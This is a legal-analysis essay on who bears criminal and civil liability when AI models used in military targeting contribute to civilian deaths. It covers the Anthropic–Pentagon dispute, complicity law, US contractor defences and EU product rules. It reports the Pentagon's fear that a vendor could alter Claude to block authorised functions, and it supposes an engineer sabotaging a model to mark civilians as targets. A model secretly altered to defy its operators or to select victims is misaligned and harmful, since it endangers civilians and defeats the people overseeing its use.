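In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how much say a vendor should have. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, gives the main dates. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

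Hegseth and President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic went to court in California and Washington because the government had relied on two legal powers.

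The courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary. Anthropic replied that it "respectfully disagrees" and that another court had already held the parallel designation unlawful (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

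On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Pentagon said it does not comment on pending litigation. In the latest published assessment, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November), Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had sided with the executive.

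Both sides acted as though a vendor keeps real power over its model. Anthropic thought its limits were worth losing a large customer for, and the Pentagon thought the company might interfere with the software. But the majority judged only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. It did not find that Anthropic had altered Claude to obstruct the military, or that it could have stopped a particular strike.

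The dispute also shows how limited this power is. Claude was part of Maven on the morning of the Minab strike, two days after Anthropic's refusal. The ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" would probably not have covered that strike anyway if a person approved it. The Pentagon could also replace the vendor, whereas subordinates usually cannot dismiss their commander. It could not do so overnight. The 180 days would have run out on 2 September, and Vincent reported on 11 September that the department was still moving classified work off Anthropic's models.

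### Developers as "de facto commanders"

Scharf and Bazzy would nevertheless treat each developer as a "de facto commander" of one layer of the system. They argue that command no longer runs only through military ranks. If a model filters thousands of people before an officer sees any names, the people who chose its training data and the score at which it marks someone have already made much of the decision. Designers can also encourage automation bias by the way they present the results.

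Fine-tuning a model shifts some discretion from commanders to vendors. If a fine-tuner lowers the default score for recommending a strike from 90 to 80 and the general never changes it, the fine-tuner has affected more lives than most of the general's officers have. A law that applied only to the last person to approve the strike would not cover the fine-tuner's decision.

But Article 28 does not make people commanders just because their decisions have large effects. Scharf and Bazzy's developers command the "digital subordinate", so a court that does not accept software as a subordinate will find that they command nobody. Influence over the officers does not make the developers commanders either, as the plantation workers in Musema's case show. Some developers may also have finished their work and left the company before the unit that uses the model existed.

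The proposal would also produce strange results. A programmer treated as a military commander could be convicted of a war crime for overlooking a risk, while the major who authorised the strike could be convicted only if he knew he was attacking civilians. Yet a programmer who labels photographs does not have a commander's authority over armed people or means of supervising them.

### Helping someone else's crime

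Complicity suits vendors better because it doesn't require them to command anyone, but there must be a crime that they helped commit. If the major honestly believed the shopkeeper was a fighter, an engineer who assisted the major was not an accomplice to a war crime.

There is an exception when a vendor's employee uses someone else to commit the crime. An engineer who trains a model to mark civilians as fighters, wanting the army to kill them, could be guilty of committing the crime through the innocent major. Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, accepts this but doubts that it will happen often, because developers have little to gain from it and colleagues would probably notice.

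More often, a prosecutor would have to prove that the vendor helped someone else commit a crime. The rules on assistance differ mainly in the mental state they require of the helper.

Under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, an accomplice must act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. In a 2016 case about bribed witnesses, trial judges at the International Criminal Court confirmed that knowing one's help will facilitate the crime is not enough. Hassan and Osman consider it highly likely that people who provide the means for crimes by autonomous weapons are responsible under this article, but their summary of it omits the purpose requirement, which is the main obstacle to holding vendors responsible. A court might infer a criminal purpose if the feature an engineer built had no other plausible use, such as a filter that selects people by religion, built for an army that has announced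 it will kill people of that religion.

**Knowledge of a group's intention.** Article 25(3)(d) does not require the helper to share the criminal purpose, but Coco stresses that it refers to a "group of persons". The contribution must probably also be significant. In 2011, International Criminal Court judges warned that without such a threshold, every landlord, grocer and taxpayer who dealt with a criminal group might be guilty. A company whose general-purpose model drafts the unit's emails could argue that its contribution is similarly insignificant.

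**Knowledge under customary law.** Outside the Rome Statute, an accomplice may need only to know that she is assisting a crime. In the 1999 *Tadić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges said that awareness of the crime's essential elements was enough. The help must have a substantial effect on the crime, but it can come from far away and long beforehand. The intelligence officer in Coco's scenario knows that others may misuse his profiling tool but does not necessarily want them to, so his guilt could depend on which court tries him.

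### The dispute over "specific direction"

The *Tadić* judges also wrote that an accomplice's acts are "specifically directed" to assist a crime. Winter relies on this phrase and concludes that aiding and abetting will not apply to software developers in most, if not all, cases.

For a while, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal would convict someone of aiding a crime only if the aid was specifically directed towards it. Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army's general staff, had sent weapons and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, which used them to commit atrocities. In 2013 the appeal judges acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved specific direction, and he might have been supporting that army's lawful war effort. This reasoning would help a vendor, since almost everything it sells to an army also has lawful uses.

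Later that year, the appeal judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected the rule when they upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, for helping rebels in Sierra Leone. The Yugoslavia tribunal's own appeal judges did the same in January 2014, in the case of the Serbian politician Nikola Šainović. Winter's conclusion therefore rests on a phrase that these courts no longer treat as a requirement. It may still be right about most developers, but the reason would be that they don't know of any crime.

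As an alternative, Winter suggests the broadest form of joint criminal enterprise, under which people who pursue a common criminal plan can be responsible for further crimes that were a foreseeable result of it. Scharf and Bazzy object that the Rome Statute contains no such rule, that the International Criminal Court has never applied it, and that the tribunal for Cambodia found no basis for it in the customary law of 1975. A vendor could also argue that the original plan has to involve a crime, and that a plan to build software that finds enemy fighters does not.

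Scharf and Bazzy's own proposal has a similar weakness. They read Germain Katanga's conviction under Article 25(3)(d) as a flexible precedent that would cover people who knowingly contribute to a system with foreseeable risks. Zamani reads the same case as confirming the strict requirement of intent and knowledge. Zamani's reading fits the outcome better. The judges convicted Katanga of helping with an attack whose purpose he knew, but acquitted him of complicity in the rapes that accompanied it, because the prosecution had not proved that rape was part of the group's purpose. That acquittal would be hard to explain if foreseeable risk had been enough.

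Scharf and Bazzy also hope that accessory liability will remove developers' incentive to stay ignorant of how their systems work. A rule based on knowledge strengthens that incentive, because an engineer who never asks is less likely to be liable than one who does. Scharf and Bazzy avoid this problem only by extending liability, at one point in their argument, to those who "should have known", which Article 25(3)(d) does not do.

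### Two suppliers of poison

Courts have convicted suppliers of products that had lawful uses. Bruno Tesch owned a company in Hamburg that supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide, to the SS. Camps used it against lice, and at Auschwitz the SS also used it to murder people in gas chambers. In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and their gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said that the prosecution had to prove that the accused knew the gas was for killing human beings, but not that they wanted it used that way. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who were hanged, and acquitted Drosihn.

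Drosihn's acquittal is the part of the case most relevant to engineers. The judge advocate saw no evidence that he could have influenced or prevented the deliveries to Auschwitz, and said that unless he was in a position to do so, even knowledge would not make him guilty. In 1948, an American tribunal in Nuremberg also acquitted three directors of the chemical company IG Farben who sat on a supervisory board of Degesch, the firm behind Zyklon B. The evidence had not shown that they had real influence over Degesch's management or significant knowledge of how customers used its products. If two other firms adapted and installed a base model, the directors of the company that trained it could make much the same defence.

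In the 1980s, the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol. He said he thought the chemical was going to the textile industry, which uses it, but Iraq made mustard gas from it and used the gas in Iran and against Kurds in Iraq. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. An appeals court raised the sentence to 17 years, and the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it to 16 and a half in 2009. Dutch law treats consciously accepting a considerable chance of a result as a form of intent, so the prosecution did not have to prove that he wanted anyone gassed. The trial court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not shown that he knew of a genocidal intent.

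Tim McFarland has compared software developers with the suppliers of Zyklon B. The comparison is legally sound, since both provide a product that others use, but the facts are usually very different. Bruno Tesch, who supplied the gas, knew that the SS was murdering people with it, while a fine-tuner who knows that 5% of a model's recommendations are wrong does not know that anyone is using the model to murder people. In one respect, a software company is more exposed to liability than a chemical supplier. Frans van Anraat could not recall the chemicals he sold once Iraq had them, but a company that hosts or updates a model continues to help the customer and may learn more each month about how the model is used.

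### Three fine-tuners

Suppose an engineer runs the team that fine-tuned the general's model. She can delay an update or withdraw it.

In one version of the case, she **knows the error rate** because her tests measured it at 41% for former military buildings, and she put it in a report that the army received. If an officer then strikes such a building in the honest belief that it is a barracks, she has not assisted a crime. If the officer knows that families live there, he commits a crime, but she learned nothing about him from her tests. She would be at greater legal risk in a court that accepts recklessness for this crime. If she saw in the logs that officers had read the warning and still approved such sites in 20 seconds, she might know enough about what they were doing to be an accomplice under customary law.

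Hiding the report would be worse behaviour, but not necessarily a war crime. The officers would have no warning, so their mistakes would more likely be honest. She would probably not be liable under the Rome Statute unless she meant the army to attack civilians, or at least knew that it would. National laws on fraud or negligent killing might still apply.

Now suppose someone **tells her of unlawful use and she keeps supplying the unit**. In March an analyst sends her records showing that the major has read files on several families, knows they are civilians, and approves the strikes to fill his quota. In April she sends the unit an update that doubles the number of names it can process. In May the major kills another family from the longer list. She is not responsible for the deaths before April, because nobody can assist a crime that is already over. But a court applying the customary standard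 could well convict her for the deaths in May, because she knew what the major was doing and her update made it easier.

At the International Criminal Court the outcome is less certain. She probably did not have the purpose of facilitating the killings. Article 25(3)(d) requires a group, and a major who deceives everyone around him is acting alone. The article would apply if the analysts and the major were working together to fill the quota with civilians and she knew it. The court could therefore convict her for helping a conspiracy but not for giving the same help to one determined killer, a distinction that is hard to justify except by the wording of the statute.

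What she is told has to be good enough to count as knowledge. An anonymous post that "the army is killing civilians with AI" would not be. If she received something more specific, it would be sensible for her to ask the customer for an explanation, hold back the update and pass the records to her director. If the director then ignored her email while the team went on helping, the email could count as the clear information that Article 28(b) refers to. An "all lawful uses" contract would not excuse either of them, since knowingly attacking civilians is not a lawful use, but it might give them fewer rights to ask about the targets, so that they learned less.

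A junior member of the team who saw the records but had no say over the update could rely on Drosihn's acquittal. That argument would be weaker if he had written the update himself.

In the last version, the engineer **doesn't know about the errors or the crimes**. Perhaps she never tested the model on former military buildings, although any competent engineer would have. She was negligent, and people may have died as a result, but negligence doesn't make someone an accomplice under any of these rules. The victims' remaining option against her company would be to sue for damages.

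### Work done before the war

Many fine-tuners finish their work in peacetime. A war crime has to take place "in the context of" an armed conflict and be associated with it, so an engineer who adapts a model two years before the conflict starts seems to fall outside war crimes law. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues more broadly that international law leaves too many prewar decisions about military technology to contractors and commanders, and proposes a body of law on just preparation for war.

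In a complicity case, the attack has to be connected with the war, but the help can come earlier. The major's strike is connected with the war, even if the engineer did her part years before. An engineer who sabotages a model in peacetime, intending it to select civilians in the next war, would be harder to charge as the main perpetrator. Her defence would argue that her own act was not associated with any armed conflict. A prosecutor could answer that the crime was the attack, which she carried out through the officers who trusted the model.

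The vendor's state of mind is a bigger obstacle to criminal liability than the fact that she fine-tuned the model before the war. An accomplice must have the required knowledge when she gives her help, and in peacetime there is usually no group planning to attack civilians for her to know about. Learning of such a plan later cannot make her earlier work criminal.

Updates change this, because each one is a new act. Suppose two engineers fine-tune a model in 2024. One resigns and, in 2026, reads in a newspaper that an officer has been using it to kill people he knows to be civilians. She has committed no crime. The other engineer still works at the company, has seen the evidence and sends that officer's unit a new version the following week. Sending that update could make the second engineer criminally responsible.

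## Can victims sue the vendor?

A civil court may order the company to pay for harm caused by careless fine-tuning, even though such carelessness is not complicity in a war crime. The claim doesn't depend on anyone else's guilt. If the major honestly believed that the shopkeeper was a fighter, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge, but the shopkeeper's relatives can still argue that a better-made model would never have ranked him so high. They can also sue the company itself, which the International Criminal Court cannot try and which usually has more money than its engineers.

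### What a civil claim has to prove

In a negligence claim, the relatives have to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the death. In a product claim, they have to prove a defect instead of carelessness. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. They are still deciding when software counts as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead.

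| | Criminal complicity | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knowledge or purpose, depending on the court | None, only a lack of reasonable care | None |
| Someone else's crime | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Actual damage | Not always, since some attempts are crimes | Required | Required |
| Link to the harm | The help contributed to the crime | The carelessness caused the death | The defect caused the death |
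| Usual standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not | More likely than not |

The last row describes American and English courts. In Germany and some other European countries, civil judges must be convinced that a fact is true, which is a higher standard of proof.

The lower standard matters most for causation. In the earlier example of 1,000 buildings, fine-tuning raised the number of civilian buildings marked as military from 20 to 50. Suppose a careful team would have kept it at 20, and that those 20 are among the 50. Then carelessness caused 30 of the 50 wrong marks, or 60%. A family whose home was one of the 50 can say, without knowing anything else, that carelessness was more likely than not the reason it was marked. If the number had risen only to 35, the share would be 15 out of 35, or 43%, and the argument would fail for every family, including the 15 the company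 harmed. American courts have accepted similar arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. Running a careful version of the model on the family's own records would give better evidence, if those records still exist.

The vendor will argue that the major caused the deaths because he approved the strike. Another person's carelessness doesn't usually excuse a company that could have foreseen it, and decades of research on automation bias make it foreseeable that a hurried officer would trust the software. But if the major knew that the family were civilians, a court could decide that his deliberate crime, and not the software, was the legal cause of their deaths. His knowledge, which makes a criminal case possible, may therefore weaken the civil case against the vendor.

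### The government contractor defence

A company that supplies the American government has a defence that ordinary manufacturers lack. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court reasoned that the government is immune when it uses its discretion to choose a design, and that suing the company for the same design would undermine that choice.

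In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), Justice Thomas restated the conditions under which federal law blocks such a claim:

- **Specifications.** The United States approved precise specifications for the equipment.
- **Conformity.** The equipment met them.
- **Warning.** The supplier told the United States about the dangers that the specifications involved. In *Boyle*, this covered dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

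The defence is a poor fit for a model whose behaviour nobody specified in detail. A contract might require a model to find 90% of known militants and return results within two seconds. It is unlikely to state how the model should treat a phone record from four years ago, because that behaviour comes from training examples, not rules written by an engineer. In an example from *Boyle*, the government specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its construction. The manufacturer can deliver the required cooling and still include a safety feature that state law demands, so the defence does not apply. The defence also generally does not cover stock products, so it is unlikely to protect a company that sells the army the same general-purpose model it sells to everyone else.

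The defence becomes much stronger if the army helped choose the design. Suppose the engineers showed officials two versions of the building model, one that marked 20 civilian buildings as military and one that marked 50, and the officials chose the second because it missed fewer enemy bases. The extra errors are then part of a design the government approved. A signature on a 400-page file that nobody read should not be enough, since American courts have refused to treat a "rubber stamp" as approval.

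Updates make the conformity condition harder to meet. If the army approved one version in March and the vendor installed another in June, the vendor has to show that the June version still met the specifications.

The warning condition gives the company a reason to pass on its engineer's report of a 41% error rate at former barracks, because it would lose the defence if it hid the report. But the condition covers only known dangers, so a vendor that never tested the model has nothing to disclose, although in a negligence claim the failure to test may itself be the breach.

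Suppose the parents of a pupil killed in Minab sued Palantir because Maven did not flag the outdated record. If the government's specifications did not address stale intelligence, *Boyle* would not help the company much. Palantir might still argue, as it told Bloomberg, that it is not responsible for the underlying data. The parents could not use the check that Palantir reportedly added after the strike to prove that Maven was defective, because a federal rule of evidence bars using later repairs for that purpose. They could introduce it only for another purpose, such as showing that the check was feasible if Palantir denied that.

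### Claims that arise from combat

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for some wrongs by its employees. It excludes claims "arising out of the combatant activities of the military" in wartime. This combatant activities exception does not mention contractors, but lower courts extended its protection to them for more than 30 years.

One of these cases involved software that helped a crew identify a target. Relatives of some passengers on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued the United States and companies that built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court in California dismissed both claims. It held that the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it directs force against in authorised combat, and that making the contractors liable would create such a duty indirectly.

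*Saleh v. Titan* (2009) went further. Iraqis who alleged abuse at Abu Ghraib prison sued Titan, which had supplied interpreters, and CACI, which had supplied interrogators. By two votes to one, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a contractor integrated into combatant activities is protected from ordinary injury claims as long as the military retains command authority. The protection applied whether or not the military had ordered or permitted the conduct. A vendor whose engineers sat in a targeting headquarters could have relied on this rule no matter how badly they had trained the model.

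In *Hencely*, the Supreme Court rejected that rule. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor Corporation, detonated a suicide vest at the American base at Bagram in Afghanistan. He killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question him. The army's investigators mainly blamed Fluor, whose supervisors had let Nayeb check out tools he did not need and walk around the base unescorted for nearly an hour. Hencely sued under South Carolina law, and the lower courts dismissed his claim because it arose from combat.

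On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court reinstated the lawsuit against Fluor by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote that the exception protects the government's own combat decisions. According to the court's summary of the ruling, state law gives way only if the conduct at issue "can fairly be treated as the military's own". Fluor had allegedly broken the military's instructions, so its conduct did not meet that test.

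Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, thought that the Constitution leaves war to the federal government and that state juries should not judge security on a base in a war zone. He predicted that Fluor would blame the military, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. His prediction is even more plausible for a targeting model, because the vendor would naturally blame the major for approving the strike, the general for setting the quota and the army for keeping a bad database. Within a week of the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were about to rethink their approach to risk and contract prices.

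After *Hencely*, a claim against the vendor depends mainly on who made the choice it challenges. If the general set the score above which a name goes to the analysts, a claim that she set it too low challenges a military decision and will probably fail. If the vendor's engineers labelled civil defence workers as militants without asking anyone, a claim about those labels concerns the company's own work. Relatives would be wise to sue over as few choices as possible.

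It is less clear what remains of *Koohi*. The *Hencely* majority did not mention it, and Hencely was an American soldier attacked by an enemy, not a foreigner killed by an American strike. A court could still hold that nobody owes such a foreigner a duty of care. The better reading seems to be that a company cannot rely on the military's freedom to make combat decisions to defend a choice the military never made, but lower courts still have to decide this.

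### Technology built for a repressive customer

*Hencely* concerns carelessness, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) made it harder to sue a company for knowingly helping a government commit abuses. The plaintiffs practised Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), they alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped the authorities identify and apprehend them. The plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law. One of them also sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act.

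On 23 June the court ruled for Cisco. It held by six votes to three that judges may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, and by eight to one that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting (*Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons). The majority did not have to decide whether Cisco had helped anyone commit torture. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor accused the majority of once again overturning precedent in the name of the separation of powers, according to *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, a commentary on the case.

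Suppose a vendor tailors a model to pick out members of a religious minority for a government that imprisons them. The tailoring might help prove purpose in a criminal court, but it no longer matters under the Alien Tort Statute, which gives victims no right to sue for assistance, even if it was deliberate. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, the Supreme Court's decision sharply limits claims against companies whose products allegedly facilitated abuses by foreign governments.

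Contractors are already trying to use the *Cisco* ruling in cases that don't involve surveillance. In 2024 a jury ordered CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqi men over abuse at Abu Ghraib. In a July brief, CACI (2026) argued that *Cisco* shows the trial court never had jurisdiction over the men's claims, and asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment.

But *Cisco* interprets two federal statutes and does not change state law on negligence, defective products or wrongful death. Oddly, the two rulings together may make it easier for a family to sue a vendor for failing to test a model than for knowingly helping to commit a war crime. A good lawyer would avoid this problem by presenting the same facts as an ordinary wrongful death.

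State-law claims can also fail when the customer is a foreign army. The family of Rachel Corrie, an American activist, and several Palestinian families sued the manufacturer Caterpillar over bulldozers that the Israeli military had used to demolish homes. In 2007 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the United States had paid for the bulldozers, so ruling against the company would have required the court to question American foreign policy. A vendor whose model reached a foreign army through American military aid could make the same argument.

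### Would new American laws help?

Congress could give victims a clearer right to sue. The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. An earlier announcement of the bill's outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties, which a company pays to the government, not to victims.

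Neither the announcement nor the report by Hashim and colleagues makes clear whether the bill would cover military use, and it may not help the shopkeeper's relatives. The phrase "unintended actions" naturally describes an AI agent breaking into a company's network during a test. But a targeting model that produces a ranking has done what its developers intended, and it was the major who took the action against the third party. If Congress wants the rule to apply to recommendations, it will have to write that into the bill. The bill should also mention combat, or vendors will argue that *Boyle* and the combatant activities exception still protect them.

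Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, has drafted a narrower bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI firms but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hencely could sue only because no federal statute had displaced South Carolina law. If Congress worded such an override broadly enough to include ordinary injury claims, and gave victims no federal right to sue, it could give vendors much of the protection that the Supreme Court refused them in April. The SAFE AI Act and two rival bills would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues.

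### The European Union's new product rules

In the EU, the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) requires a manufacturer to compensate people for death, injury and some other damage that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer took every reasonable care. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software.

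The new directive expressly covers software, whether a company sells it on a disk or runs it in the cloud, and its preamble names AI systems. Information is not a product, however, so the shopkeeper's relatives could not claim that the outdated database entry about his phone was defective. They would have to argue that the model should have handled old entries better.

A company can become the manufacturer of someone else's product if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. EU or national safety rules may define what counts as substantial. Where they don't, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

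Turning a model that summarises documents into one that ranks people for air strikes would almost certainly meet this test, but retraining it to use the army's abbreviations probably would not. If the original developer offered a military version and had assessed its risks, the change of purpose was foreseen, and the fine-tuner could argue that the rule does not cover it. The fine-tuner might still be a manufacturer because it built a finished targeting product with the base model as a component. A company that modified only part of a product is not liable for a defect in a part it left unchanged.

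The directive also helps people who cannot inspect how the system works. Once they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity or something similar makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the person shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

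Victims lose some of this help when the system is military. The EU's AI Act, which sets safety requirements for high-risk systems, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Product Liability Directive has no such exclusion, so a family can still sue over a targeting model, but they cannot get a court to presume a defect by showing that the model breached the AI Act's requirements.

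A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove carelessness and causation in other claims involving AI. The European Commission withdrew it, and national law still governs claims based on fault. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks to Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, amid renewed calls for liability rules. The proposal might not have helped victims of military AI much anyway, because its disclosure rules depended on the AI Act's definition of a high-risk system.

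### One mother, two courts

Suppose the army's database showed when someone had last confirmed each phone's owner, but the fine-tuner's engineers deleted those dates from the training examples, so the model gives old entries as much weight as new ones. The shopkeeper's mother, who lives in another town, survives him. The army admits that it relied on an outdated phone record and an AI ranking but publishes nothing else. A former engineer gives the mother's lawyers a copy of the unclassified instruction to delete the dates.

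In the American version, a California company fine-tuned the model for the US military. *Cisco* rules out a claim under the Alien Tort Statute for assisting a war crime, so the mother sues under state law for negligence and defective design. The company invokes *Boyle*. The defence fails because the contract specified speed and the share of militants the model had to find but did not cover dates, so, as in the air conditioner example, the government had not chosen the feature at issue. If officials had reviewed the deletion, understood the danger and approved it, she would have lost at this stage.

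The company then argues that her claim arises from combat. Before April 2026, a court that followed *Saleh* would have dismissed the claim. Her lawyers now answer that the company itself chose to delete the dates, and they don't complain about the general's threshold or the major's approval. Suppose the judge agrees and declines to follow *Koohi*.

She still has to prove that a model trained with dates would have ranked her son too low for the analysts to see him. Her experts need his records, the threshold and the model to show this. The government intervenes and invokes the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1953 when widows sued over a military aircraft crash. The judge accepts that the records, the threshold and the model are all secret. The leaked instruction shows a careless decision, but nobody can say whether her son would have ranked near the top anyway,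 so her claim probably fails at causation.

In the European version, a Dutch company fine-tuned the model for the Dutch armed forces and delivered it in 2027. The mother sues in the Netherlands, where the company is based. The judges must first decide which country's law applies. Under EU rules, they could apply Dutch law because the armed forces acquired the product there, though those rules suit buyers of a product better than people it was used against. The rest of this example assumes that they apply Dutch law.

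She doesn't have to prove carelessness. The company gave the model a new and dangerous purpose, so the company counts as the manufacturer. The leaked instruction makes her claim plausible, and the court orders the company to disclose its training records and test results. If the company simply refuses, the judges presume a defect. If the Dutch state forbids it to comply, the judges have to decide whether that counts as a failure to disclose, a question no court has settled yet. But she may not need that presumption, because a targeting model that doesn't account for the age of its evidence is hard to call safe.

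To prove causation, she faces the same missing records as in America. Here, though, the judges can presume causation if she shows that it is likely and that proving it fully would be excessively difficult. The army has admitted that an outdated record was behind the strike, and killing the wrong person is the kind of harm one would expect from a model that treats old and new records alike. The company then has to show that her son would have been selected anyway. It lacks the records to do that, so she probably wins. The major's 20-second review doesn't reduce what the company owes her, although the company may try to recover part of the money from others.

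She would be in a much weaker position if the company had delivered the model in 2025 and never substantially modified it, because the old directive would apply. If the company had supplied the model only to an army outside the EU, the new directive would probably not cover it, and the Dutch judges might have to apply the law of the country where her son died. Even if she wins, she may not receive much money. When the Netherlands introduced compensation for relatives' grief in 2019, it set the amounts at €12,500 to €20,000 per person.

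## What other responsibility is there if no commander can be convicted?

A judgment against the vendor would have no consequences for the general, although she set the quota and never checked how her officers met it. Some national laws make a superior's poor supervision a separate offence. The armed forces can also discipline her without a trial, and her state may owe the victims compensation even if nobody committed a crime.

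### Offences of failed supervision

Germany divides what Article 28 covers into three offences. Under section 4 of the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Code of Crimes against International Law* (2002), a superior who fails to prevent a subordinate's crime faces the same punishment as the subordinate. Section 15 punishes a superior who fails to report such a crime. Section 14 punishes a superior who "intentionally or negligently omits properly to supervise a subordinate". The maximum sentence for this offence is five years if the neglect was intentional and three if it was negligent.

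Under section 14, a court would convict the general of neglect, not of a war crime, and the prosecutor would not have to prove that she knew what the major was doing. This answers the objection that Article 28(a) turns an inattentive commander into a war criminal. But the major must still have committed a crime under the code, one that was "discernible" to the general beforehand and that she could have prevented. So section 14 could apply if the major knowingly killed civilians to fill his quota and she missed the signs, but not if he honestly believed the ranking.

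German courts may find that a subordinate committed a crime more often than the International Criminal Court would, because under German criminal law someone who foresees a result and accepts it generally counts as acting intentionally. The officer who knew that 41% of such sites were in civilian use might therefore be guilty of attacking civilians. For disproportionate attacks, however, the code requires that the attacker "definitely anticipates" the excessive harm.

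In an earlier German case, criminal liability depended on what the officer believed. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near the Afghan city of Kunduz. It killed up to 142 people, most of them civilians siphoning off fuel, according to Geneuss's *Criminal Responsibility for the 2009 "Kunduz Airstrike"*. Federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed that only insurgents were there. Without a crime by Klein, section 14 could not apply to his superiors.

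Dereliction of duty, an offence in American military law, does not depend on anyone else's guilt. The U.S. Department of Defense lists three elements: the accused had certain duties, knew or reasonably should have known of them, and neglected them, wilfully or through carelessness.

The leading example is the Court of Military Appeals' *United States v. Lawson* (1993). During a night exercise in the desert in 1988, Marine lieutenant Lawson had orders to post road guides in pairs and keep a list of their names. He left Lance Corporal Rother alone, about 400 yards from the right checkpoint, and made no list. The recovery party did not pick Rother up, and he died of exposure. Lawson argued that courts should convict an officer for a professional judgement only if he was grossly negligent. The court held that simple negligence, meaning a lack of ordinary care, was enough. The Court of Appeals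 for the Armed Forces reaffirmed negligent dereliction as an offence in *United States v. Blanks* (2018).

| | Article 28(a) | German section 14 | US dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime by a subordinate | Required | Required | Not required |
| What the commander should have noticed | The subordinates' crimes | The coming crime | Her own duty |
| What she is guilty of | The subordinates' crimes, on the prevailing view | Neglecting supervision | Neglecting a duty |
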